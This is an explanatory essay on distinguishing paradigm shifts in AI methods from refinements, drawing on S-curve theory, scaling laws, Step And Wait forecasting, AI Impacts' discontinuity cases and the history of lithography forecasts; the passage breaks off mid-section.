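# Telling a paradigm shift in AI methods from an incremental extension

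## What would make an advance a paradigm shift rather than a refinement?

A paradigm shift in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advance that starts a new curve of improvement. A refinement improves an existing method without changing its working principle or how much it gains from extra resources. The difference matters to forecasters because most AI forecasts extend past trends. Those trends already include a steady flow of refinements, but a paradigm shift can make them a poor guide to the years that follow. Forecasters have to judge an advance by what they can see when it appears, because the label is no longer useful once the new curve is obvious.

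Four advances in language models come up repeatedly in arguments about this. Language models are neural networks (programs with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) that learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word.

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, relies mainly on attention, which weighs every word of a passage against the others in a single step. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which led language modelling before the transformer, read a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary.

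A mixture of experts splits parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that sends each word to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one word, which saves computation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes after a model has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and further training moves the language model towards the answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

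Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning or to try several solutions and pick one. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to use this extra computation well, largely by rewarding successful attempts.

These advances affect different parts of an AI system, so a single verdict on them is awkward. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed research on how industries settle on a standard design and found the studies inconsistent about whether they examined a whole product, a subsystem or a component. They propose treating a complex product as a nested hierarchy, in which one part can go through a cycle of rival designs while other parts stay fixed. A jet engine works differently from a piston engine, for instance, but the aircraft still flies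 on wings. Similarly, a mixture of experts could be a new design for some layers of a transformer but a refinement of the transformer as a whole, so a claim that an advance is a paradigm shift needs to specify the level.

### The S-curve and its successors

The "curve of improvement" in the definition is usually an S-curve. A new technology improves slowly at first, while its makers are still learning and many experiments fail. Then it improves fast, and finally it flattens towards a limit. The standard formula is the logistic function:

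P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P(t) is performance at time t, L is the limit, m is the midpoint (the time when performance reaches half the limit), and k sets how steep the climb is. With a limit of 100, a midpoint in year 5 and k = 1, performance gains 46 points between years 4 and 6 but only 4 points between years 8 and 10, even if the engineers work just as hard.

The example also includes a successor technology, which people expect to replace the current one when the current one nears its limit. The successor has a limit of 400 and a midpoint in year 10.

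| Year | Existing technology (limit 100) | Successor (limit 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 73.1 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 200.0 |
| 12 | 99.9 | 352.3 |

In year 6 the successor performs about a tenth as well as the technology it will replace, in year 8 half as well, and in year 10 twice as well. Based on these numbers, an observer in year 6 would have good reason to prefer the old technology.

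Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised this picture of successive S-curves in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. As a technology approaches its limit, returns to investment fall, which creates an opening for the next technology to go through the same cycle. Foster also thought the limit could be predicted from physics. In his example, as Henderson (1994) recounts it in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, sails can turn wind into motion only so efficiently, so no refinement will take a sailing ship past a certain speed.

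The horizontal axis of such a chart sometimes shows time and sometimes resources invested, and the two give the same shape only if investment holds steady. If firms lose faith in a technology and move their money elsewhere, its curve over time flattens whether or not it is near a physical limit. Henderson cites work by Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, who found that this happened in the disk-drive industry. Firms that predicted a limit put their resources into competing technologies, which made the predictions self-fulfilling.

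### Paradigms and trajectories

The word "paradigm" entered the economics of technology mainly through Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Dosi borrowed it from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who had used it for the shared framework within which scientists do their normal work. Dosi defines a technological paradigm as a "'model' and a 'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", based on particular scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary progress within a paradigm, as engineers work through the problems the paradigm has revealed.

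Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, later described a paradigm as including a body of knowledge, much of it unwritten, and a shared view among practitioners of how to do things and improve them. It usually also includes a basic model of the product, which practitioners modify over the years. For aircraft technology, one can follow the trajectory in quantities such as wing load, take-off weight, speed and range. Cimoli and Dosi expected these quantities to improve along regular paths even when prices and market conditions changed, and they expected a break in the regularity to accompany a radical change in the underlying knowledge. This is an empirical claim and could fail in a given case.

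The distinction is harder to apply than to state, as the history of the telephone switch shows. The technical literature recognises seven generations of this equipment, which connects one caller's line to another's. Martinelli's *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* examines the skills each generation required, the technical barriers its engineers perceived, and the rules of thumb that guided their search for improvements. It finds only four paradigms: manual switchboards, electromechanical switches, electronic circuit switches and packet switches. Even the move from analogue to digital switching took place within the electronic paradigm. Packet switching, which splits a message into pieces and routes each one separately, was a new paradigm. It came from a different industry, computer networking, and abandoned the assumption that a call holds one connection open from beginning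 to end. It was also worse than circuit switching at carrying voice calls, the job telephone companies cared about most, because lost packets reduce call quality.

Martinelli's tests are explicit but still leave room for argument. Martinelli says engineers had to learn digital circuit design and Boolean algebra before they could build digital switches. Someone who applied the skills test more strictly could have counted digital switching as a separate paradigm, for a total of five.

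### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gains

AI offers something that the history of telephone switches does not, a common input that researchers can vary and measure. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In its simplest form it reads

E = a × C^(−b)

where E is the error, C is the compute spent on training, a is a constant, and b is the scaling exponent, the number that sets how fast error falls with more compute. If both axes of a chart are logarithmic, this formula gives a straight line, and b is its steepness.

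The second measure, compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this "compute efficiency gain" in its Gradient Updates newsletter, and multiplies it by the training compute to get "effective compute". A laboratory that finds a method with a gain of 3 has, in effect, three times as many chips.

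A paradigm shift can differ from a refinement in how its gain changes with compute, but the size of the gain alone does not separate them. Epoch AI counts the switch from LSTMs to transformers as software progress, along with the first reasoning models and better filtering of training data. Ten refinements with a gain of 1.3 each multiply to a gain of almost 14, and a chart of effective compute would show the same total for one invention with that gain. In the simplest case, a new method shifts the line of performance against compute to the left by a fixed factor, so small and large models gain equally. The new line may also be steeper than the old one, in which case the gain grows with compute and is called a scale-dependent gain.

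The measure counts training compute, so it also does not apply directly to test-time compute, where a model improves because its user uses more compute for each answer.

### Three meanings of a shift

People who call an advance a paradigm shift might mean any of three things, and writers often switch between these meanings.

In the sense closest to Dosi's, a paradigm shift introduces a new working principle, meaning that the advance does the job by a different mechanism from the method it replaces. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) studied how radically novel technologies such as radar, the turbojet and the polymerase chain reaction (a technique for copying DNA) come into being. In Arthur's account, invention links a purpose with an effect that people can exploit to serve it. It often begins when existing methods no longer serve the purpose well enough, which forces a search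 for a new principle. By this standard, the evidence for a shift is in the design. An engineer can compare an LSTM with a transformer on paper and see that they process a sentence differently. But many new mechanisms work badly, so a new principle does not guarantee good performance.

A trend break occurs when measured performance either jumps above its past trend or starts to rise at a different rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection of 21 historical case studies, measures a jump by how many years early it came, compared with an extrapolation of the earlier trend. It treats 10 to 100 years of progress in one step as a moderate discontinuity and 100 years or more as a large one. For example, argon flashes advanced the record for the brightest artificial light by about 1,000 years of progress at past rates (AI Impacts, 2015). Book production is an example of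 a change in rate, since its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 years shortly after the invention of the printing press.

When jumps are measured in years of progress, the same jump requires a much larger improvement in a fast-moving field. Ten years' progress is an increase of about 7% if the measure doubles every 104 years, but about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. An AI advance could therefore be very large and still fall short of a moderate discontinuity.

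The remaining candidate is a change in returns, where each further unit of compute or data yields more than before, or a new input becomes worth scaling. A steeper line in Epoch AI's picture is a change of the first kind. Test-time compute is a likely example of the second, because it would give developers something new to spend on. This meaning is the most useful to forecasters, who usually have some idea of how much compute laboratories will have in two or three years and want to know what the laboratories will gain from it.

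In Foster's picture, the successor technology works on a different principle, its curve eventually rises above the old one, and money spent on it buys more than money spent on the exhausted technology. But these three things don't have to happen together, as an invented case shows.

Suppose Method A, a way of training a network to transcribe speech, gets 20% of words wrong with 1 unit of training compute, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts its error rate by a fifth. Researchers then publish Method B, which uses the same network and mechanism but presents the training recordings in a better order. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts B's error rate by 30%. When B appears, the largest feasible training run uses 10 units, and at that size both methods get 16% of words wrong.

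| Training compute | Error of A | Error of B | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20.0% | 22.9% | 0.25 |
| 10 units | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1 |
| 100 units | 12.8% | 11.2% | 4 |
| 1,000 units | 10.2% | 7.8% | 16 |

Whether B is a paradigm shift depends on the criterion. It has no new working principle, since it changes only the order of the recordings. It causes no trend break when it appears, because the best result in the field stays at 16%. But it does change the returns to compute, raising the scaling exponent from about 0.10 to about 0.15. At a budget of 1,000 units, A would need 16 times as much compute to match B. A trend break may well follow as budgets grow, though a researcher with only 1 unit of compute would conclude that B is a step backwards.

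The reverse can also happen. Suppose B uses a wholly new mechanism, but its error line runs parallel to A's, with a constant gain of 2. The working principle is new, but the returns are unchanged. If budgets grow fourfold each year, a gain of 2 is worth six months of ordinary growth, which would hardly show on a chart. A forecaster could safely ignore B, even though an engineer would call it a revolution. Experiments are needed to measure the gain from real advances, and for the transformer they suggest that it grows with scale.

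### Why hindsight makes classification look easy

Historians of technology rarely show this confusion, because they write after the curves are complete. The best-known case is Christensen's theory of disruptive technology, which describes how a product that starts out worse on the measures most customers care about can improve until it displaces the established one. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, objected that all of Christensen's case studies concern technologies that succeeded. They omit potentially disruptive technologies that failed, such as the Iridium satellite telephone system. Christensen recommended charting the performance customers demand against the performance each technology supplies. Danneels agreed that this is fairly straightforward once the history is known. A manager who wants to use the chart beforehand has to predict both lines, with little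 past data to go on if the technology is very young.

*Critiquing the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a newsletter article from Knowledge Problem, argues that the difficulty lies in the definition of disruption. A disruptive technology must at first do well on some new measure and poorly on the standard ones, then improve quickly on the standard ones. Anyone can check the initial performance immediately, but only time will show whether the technology makes the later improvement that distinguishes it from a dead end. *Demystifying Disruption*, which tested a rival model on 36 technologies in seven markets, similarly argues that the theory has circular definitions and no predictive model.

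The S-curve has the same weakness. Henderson accepts it as a useful description after the fact, in industries from cement to heart implants, but rejects it as a way of predicting limits. She was persuaded by the case of optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Experts had confidently predicted its replacement since 1977, yet it still dominated chip-making in 1994. She observes that if X-ray or electron-beam machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change by the wavelength of light, and the end of optical lithography would have looked predictable from a formula in optics. Nothing in the record would have exposed the weakness of that explanation.

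The logistic formula shows why early data give so little help in estimating a technology's limit. Suppose the technology with a limit of 100 in the table of S-curves has a rival with a limit of 1,000 and a slightly later midpoint, at 7.3 years. Both are at 1.8 in year 1. In year 2 they are at 4.7 and 5.0, a difference within ordinary measurement error. The gap becomes unmistakable only around year 5, when they are at 50 and 91. By year 10 the first has levelled off just below 100 and the second has passed 900. Two forecasters fitting these curves in year 2 could both get a good fit with estimated limits that differ by a factor of ten.

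The definition of a paradigm shift as an advance that starts a new curve also has this defect if taken literally. It is sound as a description, but a forecaster cannot apply it until the curve exists, and by then there is nothing left to forecast. The three narrower meanings are more useful because the evidence for them arrives at different times. A new working principle is visible in the published design. A change in returns becomes visible once somebody has run the old and new methods side by side at several budgets, which in AI can happen within months. The result holds for the budgets tested, and claims about larger ones are extrapolation. Evidence for a trend break comes last, because one result above the line could reflect a new method, an unusually large budget or a test that happened to suit the model, and only later results can tell these apart.

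## Do technologies improve along successive S-curves?

If the S-curve picture is right, each technology's performance should follow a single S-curve, and its successor should start below it and overtake it only once. Anyone with long performance records can check both claims. If both hold, a forecaster who sees progress flatten has good reason to expect a successor.

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested these claims. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) examined performance data for 23 technologies and asked whether the S-curve was a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their 2005 follow-up covered 14 technologies in four markets. It counted a technology as new only if it rested on scientific principles distinctly different from those of existing ones, which is close to the first meaning of a paradigm shift, a new working principle. Sood and Tellis found that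 performance improved in irregular steps separated by long flat periods, not along a single S-curve, and that the paths of rival technologies crossed more than once or not at all.

A technology that loses its lead can regain it. Sood and Tellis recount that gas discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years, until a substantial improvement after almost 20 years put gas discharge back in front. Liquid crystal displays (LCDs) first overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and regained it for good in 2001. A forecaster who treated the 1996 crossing as final would have picked the right winner about five years early, while one who treated the tubes' recovery as final would have picked the wrong one.

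### The Step And Wait model

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned the pattern of steps and flat periods into a forecasting model and tested it against eight others. The data cover 25 technologies in six markets: external lighting, desktop memory, display monitors, desktop printers, data transfer and car batteries. They span 804 technology-years, where a technology-year is one technology observed for one year. Each market has one measure of performance, such as lumens per watt for lighting. A technology's performance in a given year is that of the best product on sale.

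The best product on sale seldom gets worse, so nearly any series of this kind will look like a staircase, and the steps alone prove little. It is more useful to ask whether the steps follow a smooth curve closely enough for the curve to help with forecasting.

The model, called Step And Wait, has two parts. One predicts how long a technology will stay flat before its next improvement, and the other predicts how large that improvement will be. Both parts combine the technology's own history with the history of all the others. For the wait, leaving out some adjustments, the prediction is

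expected next wait = w × (the technology's own average wait) + (1 − w) × (the typical wait across technologies)

where w = n / (n + c), n is the number of steps the technology has already taken, and c is a constant that the researchers estimate from the data. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that c is 2 and the typical wait is 5 years. For a brand-new technology n is 0, so the model predicts 5 years. A technology that has taken four steps at intervals of 2 years gets a weight of 4/6 on its own record, and the prediction falls to 3 years. The model can therefore make a forecast for a technology with no record at all, which an S-curve fitted to one technology can't do.

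The adjustments account for the year the technology appeared, the order in which it entered its market, the number of competing technologies, the number of steps it has already taken, and its average wait between steps so far.

Sood and colleagues compared the models by hiding the last five years of each series, 2005 to 2009, and forecasting them from the earlier data. To make the comparison fair, they made each rival curve pass through the last known data point, and they built versions of the smooth curves that also drew on data from all the technologies at once and used the same five circumstances. The errors below are medians across technologies on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.20 means that a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2.

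| Model | Assumed path | Error without the circumstances | Error with the circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the form of Moore's law) | Steady percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gupta | Irregular steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Regression on yearly changes | Irregular steps | not run | 0.55 |
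| No change | Flat line | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The most striking row is "No change", which repeats the last known value for five years. It beat all three S-curve models, with or without the five circumstances. It also beat the exponential, the form of Moore's law (computer chips double in density every 18 months or two years) and Kryder's law (hard drives double in density every 13 months). Kryder's law did badly even for magnetic storage, because its density took 28 months to double over the period of the study.

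Step And Wait deserves less confidence than its last column suggests. On a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, its error with the circumstances included was 7%, the same as for the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models and slightly worse than the 6% for "No change". Step And Wait was the best or joint best model for 10 of the 25 technologies, but for five of those ten, including arc discharge lamps and optical memory, its error was zero to two decimal places because it forecast no improvement and none occurred.

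The model did poorly on technologies that changed dramatically. Its average error was 1.39 for both light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and laser printers, which means its forecasts were out by a factor of four. Even the best rival models were out by a factor of about three for LEDs and two for laser printers. Much of the model's advantage therefore seems to come from recognising technologies that are about to stop improving. That is useful to a manager, but someone looking for paradigm shifts mostly wants to find technologies that are about to improve sharply.

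The paper also suggests that the model could have helped Sony, which kept investing in cathode-ray tubes after LCDs had first overtaken them. The test does not bear on this claim because the hidden years begin in 2005, after that contest was over. A similar suggestion about General Motors has even less support. The company spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells before lithium-ion batteries leapt ahead in the 2000s. But the study's battery data cover only galvanic cells (dating from 1780), fuel cells and flow cells, with no separate series for lithium-ion, so the advance that surprised General Motors would be at most one more step in galvanic cells.

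The S-curve could still describe a technology's whole lifetime. A century of irregular steps could trace a rough S, and five years is a short test. The study also lacks data on research spending, so it cannot test the version of the theory that plots performance against effort. But its findings do undermine the common practice of fitting the curve to a young or middle-aged technology to predict the next few years.

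### Reading a plateau

If technologies improve in steps with flat periods in between, a plateau has at least two explanations. The technology may be exhausted, or it may be between improvements. How strongly a plateau suggests exhaustion depends on how long the technology usually goes between improvements, which varies greatly among the technologies in the study.

The table below uses the average steps and waits that Sood and colleagues estimated, with steps converted from logarithms into multiples. The last two columns are a rough calculation added here. They assume that a working technology is equally likely to improve in any year, so the chance that a wait lasts at least t years is e^(−t/W), where W is the average wait. They also assume that, before the plateau began, a forecaster gave a 10% chance that the technology was exhausted. After t flat years that chance becomes

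0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−t/W))

| Technology | Average step | Average wait (years) | Chance that a wait lasts 5 years or more | Chance of exhaustion after 5 flat years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | × 1.1 | 19.7 | 78% | 13% |
| Gas discharge lamps | × 1.3 | 14.0 | 70% | 14% |
| Optical memory | × 3.6 | 10.8 | 63% | 15% |
| LEDs | × 1.4 | 3.6 | 25% | 31% |
| Optical fibre | × 8.9 | 1.9 | 7% | 61% |
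| Magnetic memory | × 1.4 | 1.3 | 2% | 86% |

Five years without improvement would mean little for gas discharge lamps but would be alarming for magnetic memory. The 10% starting figure is invented, and changing it would shift the whole last column, though not its order. The larger problem is that the average wait between improvements is uncertain for a young technology, which may have improved only two or three times.

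A plateau may even come before a large improvement. Sood and colleagues found that, after controlling for other factors, technologies with long average waits between improvements advanced in larger steps. Without those controls, the correlation between waits and steps across the 25 technologies is negative (−0.32).

When more technologies compete in a market, each improves in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. The paper's explanation is that money, researchers and laboratories are limited in the short run, so each technology gets less when there are more competitors. If so, a new technology may cause the plateau in the older one that people later cite as the reason a successor was needed. This fits the self-fulfilling predictions that Christensen found in the disk-drive industry.

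A flattening curve alone is weak evidence that a successor is coming. Even when a technology has truly reached its limit, that only leaves room for a successor, and successors often arrive late or never appear.

### Jumps, measured in years of past progress

A forecaster might instead watch for a result far above the old trend, which could mark the start of a new curve. AI Impacts has the largest collection of such jumps and measures each by how many years early the result arrived. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

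Because the calculation subtracts the years that actually passed, a technology can advance entirely by steps and still stay on its trend, without any jumps. In optical memory, for example, a step improves performance by a factor of 3.6 on average, after an average wait of 10.8 years. A typical step therefore delivers 10.8 years of progress in 10.8 years, which is a jump of zero.

The researchers had to choose a past trend for every data point, usually either a straight line or steady percentage growth. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. The jump from argon flashes was not robust. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that caused a robust jump of at least 100 years.

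| Event | Measure | Approximate jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
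| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these owe little to a new working principle. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found no better explanation for why it was built than that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its owners never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles up, against a previous record of about 1 mile, but it was inaccurate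 and carried a small payload. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

New principles can also arrive without a jump in performance. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, although the industry switched from copper to optical fibre around 1980. Penicillin produced no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous treatment was already fairly effective, though terrible to take.

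The size of a jump also depends on choices that can look minor. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The study measured 140-character messages, for which the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend. The choice of trend can also matter a lot. Grace notes that warship size had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola heading towards infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

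### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump matters more to forecasters if faster progress follows it. In Grace's count, 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of ten years or more, and in 14 of those 20 a sharp change in the rate of progress coincided with a jump. Only one other trend had a sharp change, so at most one of the 18 trends without a jump did.

Some of the changes in the rate of progress were very large. The record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The annual gain in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Grace concludes that fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

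Some of this coincidence is probably built into the method. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts generally starts measuring against the new rate only at the third point on the new trend, so it compares the first two points with the old, slower trend. A sharp acceleration will therefore tend to register as a jump or two even if there was no sudden jump in performance. The pattern also has clear exceptions. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, but nobody built a taller structure until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

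The order of events was unusual for superconductors, because a strange new material appeared before the break in the trend. Theorists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which was a surprise because the known superconductors were mostly alloys. Its jump was equal to only 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and was not robust. The following year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin and broke the trend, so an observer who followed the physics had about a year's warning.

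*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a follow-up on the AI Impacts blog, describes regularities in a wider set of cases, including the laser and the transistor. The first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and improvement usually speeds up afterwards. Both points fit the early part of an S-curve. The post finds that rapid but little-known progress often precedes a major advance, which can shrink or remove the measured jump. It gives computer hardware as an exception to the usual speedup, since hardware kept improving smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

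One reader commented that an analyst who is free to choose the measure and the period can find a smooth trend for any invention, so finding one is worthless. That seems too strong for AI Impacts' main results, because the researchers found many trends that were not smooth. But the objection is a fair warning about any single case, especially one picked after the fact.

### How often should a forecaster expect a jump?

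Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. This figure is easy to misuse because many of the trends cover centuries. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

The two rates can give very different answers for a fast-moving field. If a field sets a new record every month, a rate of 1.4% per data point implies about a 16% chance of a large robust jump each year, roughly 150 times the rate per year of history. Neither figure transfers well to such a field, because monthly records arrive much more often than most of the records in the study, and a jump worth a century of progress is a far greater achievement when progress is fast.

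The choice of cases pushes all of these figures up. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. It then chose cases partly because they looked likely to contain a jump, and it describes the result as a loose upper bound. Trends were also smoother when the measure was closer to the purpose of the activity. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

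An independent forecaster tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not chosen entries for their discontinuities. After reading mostly encyclopaedia entries, the forecaster judged that 12 of the 50 had seen a big discontinuity. If closer study confirmed a third of these, which is a guess, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

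A reply from the AI Impacts side pointed out that the two exercises stop at different stages. The 32% is the share of already promising candidates that held up under detailed measurement, whereas the 50 technologies had only been through something like the first screening. Eight of the 50 also appeared in AI Impacts' investigation. The forecaster had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. Applying that rate of three in seven to the forecaster's 12 gives about 5 in 50, or 10%.

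The two routes roughly agree, but the overlap is too small for this to be strong evidence. The reply also raised an issue that matters for AI. Some entries on the list, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many trends, so they are more likely to have a jump somewhere than any one of those trends is. About 10% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an ordinary technology has a large robust jump at some time in its history. The chance for a particular measure over a particular few years should be much lower unless there is specific evidence for a jump.

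### Thresholds and the intercontinental missile

Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by crewed ship or plane. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the record at 288 knots in 1945, for the Lockheed Constellation airliner. The Soviet R-7 missile raised it to about 10,000 knots in 1957.

The size of that jump followed from the way a ballistic missile works. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone and can only go far if it goes fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle has a range of

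R = 2u² / g

where u is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To count as a jump of less than 100 years, the first intercontinental missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots. At that speed the formula gives a range of less than 300 kilometres. Grace estimates that even the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots. So the first ballistic missile to cross the ocean at all was certain to be far faster than any plane of the time.

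Rocket speed was also rising faster than aircraft speed. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have forecast a jump in the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic once rockets were fast enough to cross it. The record for crossing the Atlantic did not show that this jump was coming, because it excluded rockets that fell short.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight followed the same pattern. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster as their range grew, and the 1919 crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

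The same thing happens with Method B, the hypothetical way of training a speech recogniser, which breaks no record until budgets pass 10 units. A forecaster who knows both methods' error lines and the path of budgets can estimate when the record will break. The forecast requires knowing that a rival is improving faster, what threshold it must cross, and how fast it is approaching that threshold. The missile example, though, is a reconstruction made sixty years later, and Grace does not claim that anyone made the forecast at the time.

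Nuclear weapons had no such trend. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The early nuclear bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. No series of weaker fission explosives came before them, partly because a fission chain reaction needs a critical mass. The same commenter on the AI Impacts post argued that the evidence was in physics instead, because measurements available in the early 20th century of the masses of uranium and the atoms it splits into would have shown how much energy fission could release.

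### Image recognition and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

The first is image recognition. From 2010, programs competed each year to name what was shown in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012 a program called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a design that looks for the same small visual patterns in every part of an image. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that the jump equalled 3 years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the raw error rate, 4 years by its logarithm, or 6 years by its reciprocal.

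These figures rest on two years of earlier results. Two points fit a straight line, an exponential or almost any other curve, so the shape of the trend before AlexNet is unknown. By AI Impacts' standard, AlexNet was not a discontinuity, although it persuaded most of the field to adopt deep neural networks (networks with many layers). Its working principle was not new in 2012 either. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, an earlier convolutional network, to 1998.

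Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by Elo, a score that rises as a player beats stronger opponents. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump it singles out, in 2008, was worth four years.

AlexNet and the 2008 chess result were about equally far ahead of their trends, but the chess result stands out on a graph because it broke a regular pattern more than two decades old. How surprising a result looks depends on the length and regularity of the earlier trend as well as on the size of the advance. This is a problem for AI, because new benchmarks appear often and few have a long history. Grace was cautious about drawing conclusions from two series, and both end before the large language models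 whose trends now matter most to forecasters.

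## Do successor technologies arrive on schedule?

Performance records show when a technology improved, but checking whether its successor arrived on time also requires dated forecasts. Chipmaking has an unusually long run of these. Forecasts that optical lithography would soon be replaced led Henderson to reject the S-curve as a way of predicting limits, and they continued long after 1994. They were usually wrong about the date and often about the replacement. Aviation has both a forecast of a successor that came true and a field where no successor has arrived for half a century.

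### The predicted limit of optical lithography

In optical lithography, a machine called an aligner shines light through a template, the mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Chipmakers then strip away the exposed resist, and the pattern left behind guides the next stage of manufacture. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so engineers judge an aligner mainly by the smallest feature it can print. In the late 1960s that was 10 to 15 micrometres. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres.)

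A formula from optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens. The constant k1 covers everything else, including the chemistry of the resist. Henderson, who interviewed over a hundred people in the industry, reconstructs how experts applied the formula in 1977. They thought it would be hard to use light with a wavelength below about 0.24 micrometres. They took 0.167 as the largest practical NA and 1 as the value of k1, which gave

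1 × 0.24 / 0.167 ≈ 1.44 micrometres

Aligners of the time used a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres and could print features of about 2.6 micrometres, so features could shrink by less than half according to the calculation. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the industry expected one or the other to take over before the end of the 1980s.

The formula was correct, but two of its three numbers were based on 1977 practice, and an assumption about focus helped keep one of them fixed.

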